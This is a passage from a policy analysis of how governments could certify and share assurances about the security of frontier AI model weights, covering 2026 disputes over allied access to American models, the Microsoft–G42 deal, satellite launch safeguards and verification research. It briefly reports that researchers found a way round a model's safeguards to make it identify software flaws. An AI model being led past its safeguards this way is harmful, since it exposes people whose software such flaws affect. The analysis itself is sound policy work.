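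Step 7 has a gap because Britain's existing duty to report incidents may not cover the theft of a file. Since 2018 the larger cloud providers in Britain have had 72 hours to report incidents that substantially affect their services, but secretly copying a file does not interrupt the service. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was meant to widen such duties and bring large data centres under regulation. The British government would still need an explicit duty to tell the US government.

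If the US government or the developer lost confidence in the site, the developer could withdraw the encryption keys, though that might not stop someone from using a copy made earlier.

### What Microsoft and G42 promised

Companies and governments have already tried something similar in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's ties to China. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments, both of which had been consulted.

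The text of the arrangement between Microsoft and G42 is not public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. He also acknowledged that the companies still had to work out how to protect model weights. The arrangement therefore left much of the job of policing it to Microsoft, a private company and an investor in G42, whereas in industrial security that job belongs to the host government. Microsoft had a reputation to protect, but it also had a reason not to upset its partner.

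American officials later asked for more direct assurances. In October 2024 the Commerce Department began offering approved foreign data centres easier access to advanced chips. Applicants had to describe their security and accept on-site reviews by American officials, and the department could seek assurances from the host government. When the United States and the UAE agreed on a large AI campus in May 2025, the UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent technology from being diverted.

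The abandoned AI diffusion rule contained the fullest set of conditions for data centres in allied countries. It would have required FedRAMP High, which is one of RAND's requirements for SL4.

These cases show that hosts will accept demanding terms to get American chips. The terms are a weaker precedent for mutual recognition, because the United States set most of them and offered no comparable assurance in return.

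### Could a small developer afford it?

Hosting may also answer the objection that only giants could pay for certification, because a start-up could rent space on a certified cluster, just as a small defence firm can read secret drawings at the prime contractor's office. A start-up cannot build its own SL5 site. IFP expects full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the government should own them. The start-up would still have to vet its own staff and secure their logins, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to do this.

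An expensive certificate could make small developers depend on renting from their competitors, because most large clusters belong to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models themselves. Governments could limit this dependence by requiring certificates only for models whose theft would endanger the public. RAND's levels are likewise meant only for weights that are critical to secure, and there is no point in guarding copies of a published model.

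Companies left to decide their own security also have reason to spend too little on it. As IFP points out, a developer suffers only part of the harm if its model is stolen, and one that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't can fall behind them. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage, at least among developers in the countries that adopted it.

### British questions about Californian servers

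Now suppose the developer keeps the weights in California, and the British government fears that spies will steal them and use the model against British hospitals or banks. It asks the US government how well the developer protects the weights.

| Step | Legal basis today | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. London asks Washington for an assurance | Existing cooperation on AI, with no duty to answer | Exists |
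| 2. Washington names a responsible authority | The President can give an agency the task, but not new power over private companies | Partly exists |
| 3. The authority inspects and tests the clusters | The developer's consent | New, unless it consents |
| 4. The authority vets people who can copy weights | The June 2026 memorandum offers willing companies help with vetting | Partly exists |
| 5. The authority checks foreign owners | Investment reviews, and ownership rules for cleared companies | Partly exists |
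| 6. Washington sends London the certificate | Classification rules and the 1961 agreement | Exists |
| 7. The developer reports changes and suspected thefts to Washington | No general federal duty | New |
| 8. Washington passes the reports to London | No agreement requires it | New |

Step 6 is easier than it looks because officials can classify their own assessment of a company's weaknesses if disclosure would damage national security, even though they cannot normally classify the company's weights. The 1961 agreement would then oblige Britain to protect the certificate, though not the weights it describes. Washington could therefore include test results and unfixed faults that it could never put in an unclassified certificate.

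Unlike most other steps, step 5 has a partial legal basis. Since 2018, American law has allowed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to share some confidential information with allied governments for national security purposes. But the committee seldom reviews small ownership stakes.

Steps 3 and 7 are the difficult ones. Without a new law, Washington could certify only developers that agreed to let inspectors in and report thefts. It could offer them a contract requiring both in return for help with vetting, intelligence about threats and a certificate that foreign customers would recognise. Developers would have a reason to be truthful, because knowingly making a material false statement to federal officials is a crime. They could leave when the contract ended, but the certificate would then have to lapse and Washington would have to tell London why.

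Because of California's rules on background checks, the sensitive findings from step 4 would have to stay with federal officials. Britain would learn how many people the US government had vetted, but not their names.

British officials might reasonably doubt a certificate from a government that wants its AI companies to succeed. They could ask to send their own specialists with the American inspectors, as partner governments can when the Pentagon assesses a foreign company's cyber security. Security product certification and advisory missions to nuclear sites are other models for outside review. The developer and Washington might object to showing the developer's defences to foreigners, but two or three cleared British observers at one test a year would add little risk. The observers would also see how the American team worked, which they could not learn from a certificate.

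A voluntary scheme along these lines could start without action by Congress, and would probably attract the developers with the best security. Britain would then know the least about the companies it was most worried about. It could treat the lack of a certificate as a warning, but only a law could force an unwilling developer to admit inspectors.

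## Do allies trust each other enough to apply this to AI?

The British government would have little reason to rely on a certificate about servers in California unless it expected the US government to keep its side of the arrangement. For much of 2026, US officials and their allies disagreed on the more basic question of who outside the United States could use or test the newest American models. The US government decided case by case, and neither NATO membership nor a security agreement gave an ally a recognised claim to access.

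### Who got Mythos first

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. It withheld the model from the public but let about 50 organisations use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, and EU institutions openly demanded access.

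Anthropic chose these partners itself, but the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June, the same day that President Trump issued an executive order on previews of new models.

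Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can voluntarily give the US government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not mention allies, and the threshold for a "covered" model is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under a published law.

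### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied at once by switching off both models for everyone.

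The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it says that testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

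Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the directive barred its British staff from using Fable 5, just as it barred Russian citizens. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The AUKUS export exemption did not help Britain or Australia, because it is part of the State Department's arms rules and this order came from the Commerce Department.

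American users got the models back first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still in talks with officials about when foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important models, staff to help its testers and a large allocation of computing power. It announced no such commitments to allied governments.

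### "Trusted partners" at Evian and Ankara

The leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met at Evian in France while the directive was in force. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had discussed a way around it with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner. Under the proposal, selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access to advanced American models, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

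The scheme would work differently depending on whether the partners are countries or companies. If they were countries, it could resemble a general security agreement, with each government taking responsibility for the users on its territory. If they were companies, Washington would have a list of approved customers and could add or remove names without negotiating with anyone. The summit did not settle the question. RUSI reports that the leaders and AI executives did not discuss the directive when they met, and that they reached no conclusions.

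In practice Washington moved towards a list of companies. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House insisted participation was voluntary.

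Before NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the Estonian cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that AI was changing the threats the alliance faced and that NATO had to adapt. But Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention access to American models, and the summit does not appear to have produced an agreement on that access. NATO has security inspectors and common classification levels, but no authority over a commercial product that one member controls.

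### British testers wait their turn

Since 2023 leading developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test many of their models before release. In September Anthropic withheld a model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave access only to a set of American organisations. The decision caused concern in the British government, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

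On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said Washington made the request because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and because "they're American companies".

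The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was either recent or loosely applied, because Anthropic had worked with British and American testers in the same weeks before it launched Fable 5. The story also appeared at an awkward time, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the American testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration had finalised that framework in August but had not published it.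 Britain therefore appeared to have regained access, but it had no published rule to rely on if Washington changed its mind again.

There has been no comparable public dispute since, though the terms for foreign users are still unclear. In November Anthropic began offering a newer model to "vetted organizations" through its own verification programmes. The product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, does not list the countries whose organisations can apply.

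### Why the agreements did not help

The United States did not break its security agreements in any of these disputes. The agreements did not cover Fable 5 because it was a commercial product, and even if they had, they would not have obliged Washington to share it. An ally that had kept American secrets perfectly for 60 years therefore had no legal ground to complain in June.

Nor would a better record of keeping secrets have answered most of the American concerns.

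| American decision | Reported reason | Could a security assurance from an ally have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive of 12 June | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Partly, by vouching for particular users |
| June request about GPT-5.6 | Unspecified security concerns | Perhaps, if officials feared leaks or misuse by partners |
| September request about British testers | American systems had to be secure first | No, because the concern was about timing |

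The third case is the most telling because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and AUKUS and has exchanged secrets with the United States since the Second World War. American officials wanted a head start, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they doubted the institute's security or competence.

Being a close ally still had some value. Britain was among the first countries to evaluate Mythos, and it apparently got the September request reversed within three weeks. But the institute's expertise and its relations with developers probably explain the early access better than any treaty. Other Five Eyes members have the same intelligence agreements but no equally prominent testing body, and they hardly appear in accounts of these disputes.

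### Using a model and knowing that it is safe from thieves

The 2026 disputes were about access to models, not how well developers protect the weights. Britain could receive an accurate security certificate for Anthropic's data centres and still have no access to Mythos.

The US government's reluctance to share access to models is only weak evidence about whether it would share assurances about a developer's security. Giving an ally early access means giving up part of the US head start. A security certificate gives away much less, although it reveals something about the developer's weaknesses. American and British interests are also closer on preventing theft than on sharing access. American officials who consider a model decisive have good reason to keep China from stealing it, and so do British officials.

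The access disputes still matter for assurance. A government that cannot test a model has to guess what a thief could do with it, so it cannot judge whether SL3 protection is enough. In the disputes, American officials also relied on a classified threshold and an unpublished framework, and issued at least one order without explanation. If the same officials stopped renewing a certificate, London might not learn whether the developer had failed a test or the White House had changed its policy.

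Early testing would be a good way to try a small version of industrial security. Companies usually protect government secrets, but a government that tests an unreleased model is protecting a company's secret. The June order reflects this by making American agencies' access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cyber security and insider risk. Britain could offer developers and Washington a similar assurance about the AI Security Institute. That would be far easier than certifying a commercial data centre, since the institute is part of the government and has few staff. If Washington still refused access, both sides would know that British security was not the reason.

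### How a trade dispute nearly ended an agreement

The agreement between South Korea and Japan shows how an unrelated quarrel can endanger a working security arrangement. Both countries are American allies and worry about North Korea. In 2012 they were about to sign an agreement to protect each other's military information, but Seoul called off the ceremony because of public anger over Japan's former colonial rule. They signed it in November 2016, mainly to share intelligence on North Korean missiles directly instead of through Washington.

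Two years later South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans forced to work for it during the Second World War. In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and in August it decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations. Japan said it was worried about South Korea's export controls, while South Korea saw the measures as retaliation for the court ruling. On 22 August South Korea announced that it would end the military information agreement, although the dispute was not about the handling of military secrets.

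The United States pressed Seoul to reconsider. On 22 November, hours before the agreement was due to expire, South Korea suspended its decision to end it, but maintained that it could still do so at any time. That uncertainty lasted until March 2023, when a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, fully restored the agreement as part of a wider reconciliation with Japan.

The agreement survived, and the two countries remained able to use it throughout. This suggests that a formal agreement is harder to abandon than an informal arrangement, since Seoul had to give notice and then had three months to reconsider. But a powerful ally of both countries also helped preserve it. If Washington threatened to end an agreement on AI security with Britain or Japan, there would be no stronger ally to persuade it to stay.

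### Would a formal scheme have held?

A formal scheme might have prevented much of the improvisation of 2026. If allied governments had vouched for particular users, as they do for cleared engineers and factories, the June directive could have exempted British testers, or a European power company using Mythos to repair its own network, while still shutting out unknown users.

Published rules would also make it more embarrassing for a government to reverse itself. RUSI argues for shared standards on access partly because, without them, each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Chatham House says that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a common crisis.

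The history of the atomic bomb supports a more pessimistic view. Britain and the United States agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on the bomb, and British scientists joined the American project. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped nearly all further sharing of atomic secrets with any country, including Britain. Yet the two governments' signals intelligence agreement, signed five months earlier, continued undisturbed. The Americans evidently trusted the British with some of their most sensitive intelligence, but regarded the bomb as too important to share.

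Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. Britain's ability to contribute something of its own seems to have been a large part of the reason it regained access, since being a proven ally had not been enough.

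Agreements may still be useful despite this precedent. The Quebec agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they voted. A public agreement backed by legislation would have been harder to override by accident. But a government that believes a new model will decide its security for years will probably find a way out of any promise to share it. An agreement on routine access to slightly older models, or on assurances about theft, would require less of Washington, so it would have a better chance of lasting.

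### Models of their own

Allies have responded partly by trying to depend less on American models. RUSI points to the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a strategy for open-source AI tools developed in the EU and a proposed law to expand European computing infrastructure. In Britain, a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Burnham is also seeking a wider international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

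Plans of this size take longer than a few weeks to prepare, so the June directive is very unlikely to have caused them. But it gave their supporters a vivid example, because users in allied countries lost access to a leading model overnight. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring genuine independence. A British model might still run on American chips, and training one that matched the best American models would cost billions of pounds.

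The British coalition would have a security advantage because its defence companies already have experience of government inspections and staff vetting, which most AI developers lack. If the British government paid for the model and controlled it, officials could also require the companies to protect the weights as they protect other military secrets. If the model were good enough for American officials to worry about its theft, they would need an assurance from Britain that it was secure, which Britain could offer in return for American assurances.

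Countries that cannot afford a frontier model may turn to models whose weights anyone can download. Singapore's national programme has built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a country does not need Washington's permission to run its own AI, but it would still be exposed if thieves stole a more powerful American model.

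## Could the arrangement work between states that are not allies?

Britain and the United States have exchanged secrets since the Second World War, and each would lose a great deal by lying to the other about a factory. The United States and China spy on each other's companies instead. The case against using industrial security between rivals like these has four premises:

- An assurance is only as reliable as the government that gives it.
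- A rival may gain from giving a false one.
- A rival that receives details of a developer's security may use them to steal from it.
- Rivals share no flow of secrets that either could cut off as a punishment.

All four are largely true of the United States and China. But they are much stronger objections to some parts of the system than to others. Both governments also have reasons to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

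### How much is a Chinese assurance worth?

Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese developer keeps its unreleased weights safe from theft. Honest inspectors might approve nine in ten well-guarded sites and one in ten of the others, so their approval would raise the officials' estimate to 90 per cent. If the Chinese government would approve every well-guarded site and about eight in ten of the others, its approval would raise the estimate to only about 56 per cent. The officials would learn very little from that approval, even if the site were well guarded.

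Beijing could have several motives for falsely answering "yes", such as hiding an embarrassing theft or giving Washington one less reason to tighten chip controls. Even a truthful "yes" would not cover what the Chinese government itself might do with the model, which probably worries Washington more.

China does, however, have its own reasons to guard against theft by outsiders. GMT Eight's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line* (2026) reports that Beijing ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, then tightened its rules on deals that could take Chinese technology, data and talent abroad. A government that restricts lawful sales in this way presumably wants to prevent theft too. American officials could therefore believe that China tries to protect its developers, even if they don't trust its assurances that it has succeeded.

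Former enemies have worked together to prevent theft. For two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for fences, sensors and better record-keeping at Russian nuclear sites, because both governments feared that thieves would sell nuclear material. Russia kept Americans out of its most sensitive warhead plants, and it ended most of the work in late 2014, after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. Russia also needed American money in the 1990s, whereas China does not need it now.

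### Telling a possible thief about the locks

A certificate that listed a developer's faults, or how many people can copy its weights, would help a foreign intelligence service plan a theft. The United States already accuses Chinese hackers of stealing a Navy missile design and Chinese companies of distilling American models. China has similar reasons for caution. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argue that even talks on AI safety are useful to Washington because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

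The United States and China would not run equal risks, because the country that is behind has more to gain from a stolen model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumed in July 2026 that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many leading Chinese models also have published weights, so other countries can get them without theft.

Rivals could exchange much less information than allies do. NATO's one-page form gives an ally too little detail about a factory, but a short form would suit the United States and China better than a full certificate. This form might name the developer and the standard it follows, and omit any faults.

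The United States and China also have little reason to help each other's developers improve their security, because each government would like the other's developers to be secure against everyone except its own spies. American intelligence agencies presumably want to know what Chinese developers are doing, and Chinese agencies certainly want to know about American ones.

### What could either side withhold?

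Washington has ways to put pressure on China, although it cannot punish China by withholding secrets, as it could an ally. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping made looser controls on American chips one of his main requests when he visited Washington in September. The two governments also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026).

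These are clumsy ways to enforce a promise about one company's servers. Cancelling chip sales over a doubtful certificate could end a trade truce that matters far more to both governments. Both would know this, so the threat would not be very credible.

### American satellites on Russian and Chinese rockets

The United States has sent satellites containing valuable technology to rivals' territory before. From the late 1980s, American manufacturers wanted to use Chinese rockets, and later Russian ones, but the US government did not want either country to study the satellites, so it negotiated technology safeguards agreements. The 1988 *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards* with China covered possible launches of the Asiasat and Aussat satellites.

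The *Agreement on Technological Safeguards Associated with the Launch of the INMARSAT-3 Satellite* (1994) shows in detail how Americans could control hardware on foreign soil. The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan signed it for one launch on a Russian Proton rocket from the Baikonur Cosmodrome in Kazakhstan. It set these rules:

- An American-registered aircraft brought the satellite. Local navigators could join the crew but not enter the cargo area, and customs officers could read the manifest but not inspect the cargo.
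- Americans trained by their own government controlled access to the satellite 24 hours a day and escorted all foreign visitors. The US government, or an American firm it chose, issued the badges.
- American officials could inspect the rooms set aside for the satellite without warning the hosts or even the American manufacturer. They could watch other agreed areas by closed-circuit television.
- The manufacturer could tell the Russians only what they needed to attach and launch the satellite, such as its weight, dimensions and centre of gravity.
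- If the rocket crashed, Americans could join the search. The hosts had to return any piece of the satellite they found without examining or photographing it.

Russia received similar protection for its Proton rocket. Russians escorted foreigners near it, and the Americans agreed not to use their monitoring to collect Russian technology. If Washington decided that someone might have broken the rules, it could suspend the export licence.

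Under this arrangement, the United States guarded its own property at Baikonur. It still needed the hosts to let Americans in and to return any debris, but it did not need a Russian certificate that the building was secure. At Samlesbury, by contrast, the British government guards American secrets and the Pentagon relies on its assurances.

The same method worked less well in China, where many of the launches took place inside a military base at Xichang. The House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), known as the Cox report, described many lapses by the Americans. The Pentagon usually sent one or two monitors, although a 1993 Air Force order called for two to four at all times. Private guards slept on duty. One monitor tested security by breaking into the satellite building, and nobody noticed until the monitor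 tapped the security supervisor on the shoulder.

The hosts did not always cooperate either. In September 1992 Chinese technicians worked for three days just below Freja, a Swedish satellite under American safeguards, after it was on the rocket. The site commander stopped the American monitor from watching. Chinese officials later argued that monitoring was unnecessary because they could be trusted not to take technology.

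The committee found no witness who could confirm that China had obtained controlled technology through lapses at launch sites. It did not rule out a leak, because a spy left alone with a satellite for two hours could look inside it without leaving a trace.

### The crash of Intelsat 708

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over at launch and hit a hillside about 22 seconds later. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number at about 100.

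Chinese officials kept the Americans away from the wreckage for about 12 hours. They may have been making the site safe, removing bodies or searching for the satellite's encryption equipment. The only American monitor believed the team had recovered this equipment, but when Loral's engineers examined the debris in California, they found it was missing.

The committee was more concerned about American engineers' role in reviewing the crash. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover another launch, so the Chinese launch company asked Wah Lim, a Loral vice-president, to lead one. Engineers from Loral, its competitor Hughes and other Western companies met their Chinese counterparts in California and Beijing. The work had no export licence, no government monitor attended, and Loral sent the findings to China before any American official had reviewed them.

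Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The Western engineers pointed out two other possible causes, and after further tests the Chinese settled on a fault in one of the places the engineers had named. An American interagency review concluded in 1998 that the advice could make Chinese rockets more reliable. Its main concern was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose failures, which could help with missiles as well as satellite launches. But it judged this guidance system an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles. China rejected the committee's accusations.

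Congress moved satellites to the stricter arms export list, and American-built satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets. Guards and badges were meant to stop Chinese spies, but the most serious leak came from Western engineers trying to solve a customer's problem. An inquiry into a theft at an AI developer would carry a similar risk. If American experts helped a Chinese developer find out how someone had copied its weights, they would also teach it how to keep American spies out.

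An American developer could use the satellite method in a country that is not an ally, such as the United Arab Emirates, by putting its own staff in charge of a locked machine room. This would be harder than protecting a launch, because a data centre runs for years, while preparations at a launch site typically took five to eight weeks and ended with the satellite out of reach in space. The method would not help with American worries about Chinese model weights in China, because the United States has no property there to guard.

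### Evidence instead of promises

Researchers who study AI agreements between rival states generally look for facts that each state can check for itself. Most of their proposals would limit the training or use of AI rather than protect it from theft.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, divides the task in two. A state must check that its rival's declared computing power is doing what the rival claims, and that the rival has no undeclared data centres or hidden collections of chips. The study proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

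- security features built into AI chips
- two layers of external devices that watch the chips
- programmes that protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Several layers can work well together even if each is unreliable. If each of six layers had only a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they really were independent, at least one would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The layers are less useful against theft, because they are meant to catch a government or company that breaks its promises, and the government that made the promise may not know that a spy has copied a model.

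One type of device could help with both problems. A foreign expert could measure the hardware limit that the SL5 draft puts on data leaving a weight enclave, but each government would suspect the other's device of spying. To address this, arms control experts have suggested that the inspecting state bring several identical devices and the host pick one at random to install and another to take apart. This would still not cover copies of the model kept elsewhere.

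Many of the ideal tools for verifying international AI agreements do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. But inspectors from a rival government could also report a site's layout, suppliers and staff to their intelligence service.

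*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes ways to verify and enforce an agreement, but it does not cover the central problem of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Allies have national security authorities partly to do this checking. The paper also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Its estimate that outsiders can detect a data centre as powerful as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips rests on a single analysis.

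*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them. It also finds unsolved technical problems in proving to another state that an AI system has particular properties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that evaders could use published research on verification as a guide.

Governments sometimes accept intrusive checks by outsiders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency because they believe nuclear war would be a catastrophe. According to the paper, governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably be similarly worried. It notes that leading AI figures in both countries signed a 2023 statement on the risks. Their governments, however,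 did not sign it. Nuclear inspectors also have a limited role. They mainly check that a state is not diverting material to weapons, while each state remains responsible for protecting the material from theft. The agency sends experts to review that protection only when a state invites them.

### The parts that need little trust

Four parts of industrial security could still work between the United States and China, in a reduced form.

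| Part | Use between allies | Use between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | Vouches for companies and answers for mistakes | Gives the other side someone to call |
| Common standard | Helps one state accept another's certificate | Each state applies it to its own developers for its own benefit |
| Incident notices | A full report, followed by an inquiry | A short warning of a danger to the other side |
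| Declared sites | The host government inspects them | The other side looks for omissions, using satellite images and intelligence |

A common standard may be the easiest of these, since RAND and the SL5 Task Force have already published standards that Chinese developers are free to use. A list of sites would reveal little about large data centres that satellites can already see, but governments might refuse to declare smaller or military ones.

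Incident notices would be more valuable but more awkward to send. If a powerful American model were stolen, a warning could give Chinese hospitals and banks time to prepare for attacks. But if the Chinese government was behind the theft, the warning would reveal that the Americans had discovered it. The US government would probably wait until it had a good idea who the thief was, and by then the warning might be too late to help.

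The two governments have begun to discuss such notices. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the White House that week, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News reported on 26 September (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

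Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They also do not appear to have said whether a stolen model would count as an incident. They had planned another round of talks for November but do not seem to have announced a result.

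Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and a global alert system would come last. Bessent's approach is more practical, because a warning can be useful even if the recipient doubts it. For example, if China warned of a flaw in widely used software, American experts could test for it themselves.

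### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

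The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Incident reporting is also a part of industrial security, and one that could work between rivals. The G20 members would have a second such part if they also named an authority to send and receive the reports. Independent checks would be harder, because China and the United States would first have to agree on who counts as independent.

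The public descriptions do not mention theft of model weights. Britain could propose making suspected theft reportable, but, as with the American-Chinese channel, the thief might be among those who receive the report.

Politics may prevent even a modest text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and may prefer to work through that organization.

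### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It would do the same for AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

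EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that China's draft controls distinguish transferring a technology from giving customers access to a service that uses it. A Chinese company could therefore let foreigners use some models online without exporting the models. Advance registration for some transfers began on the day the draft came out. The public could comment until 15 November, and China does not appear to have published a final list.

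These rules could make an agreement slightly easier. Registration should show the commerce ministry which companies plan to send important AI technology abroad, so the ministry could plausibly be the named authority for questions about that technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security is a similar body. Officials in both countries would then at least use comparable categories, such as weights, chips and access to online services.

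But export controls restrain only companies that apply for licences, so they would not stop spies. The draft could also make verification harder. Chinese officials might refuse to let a foreign inspector study how a Chinese developer protects a restricted model, because they might treat what the inspector would learn as an export of technology.
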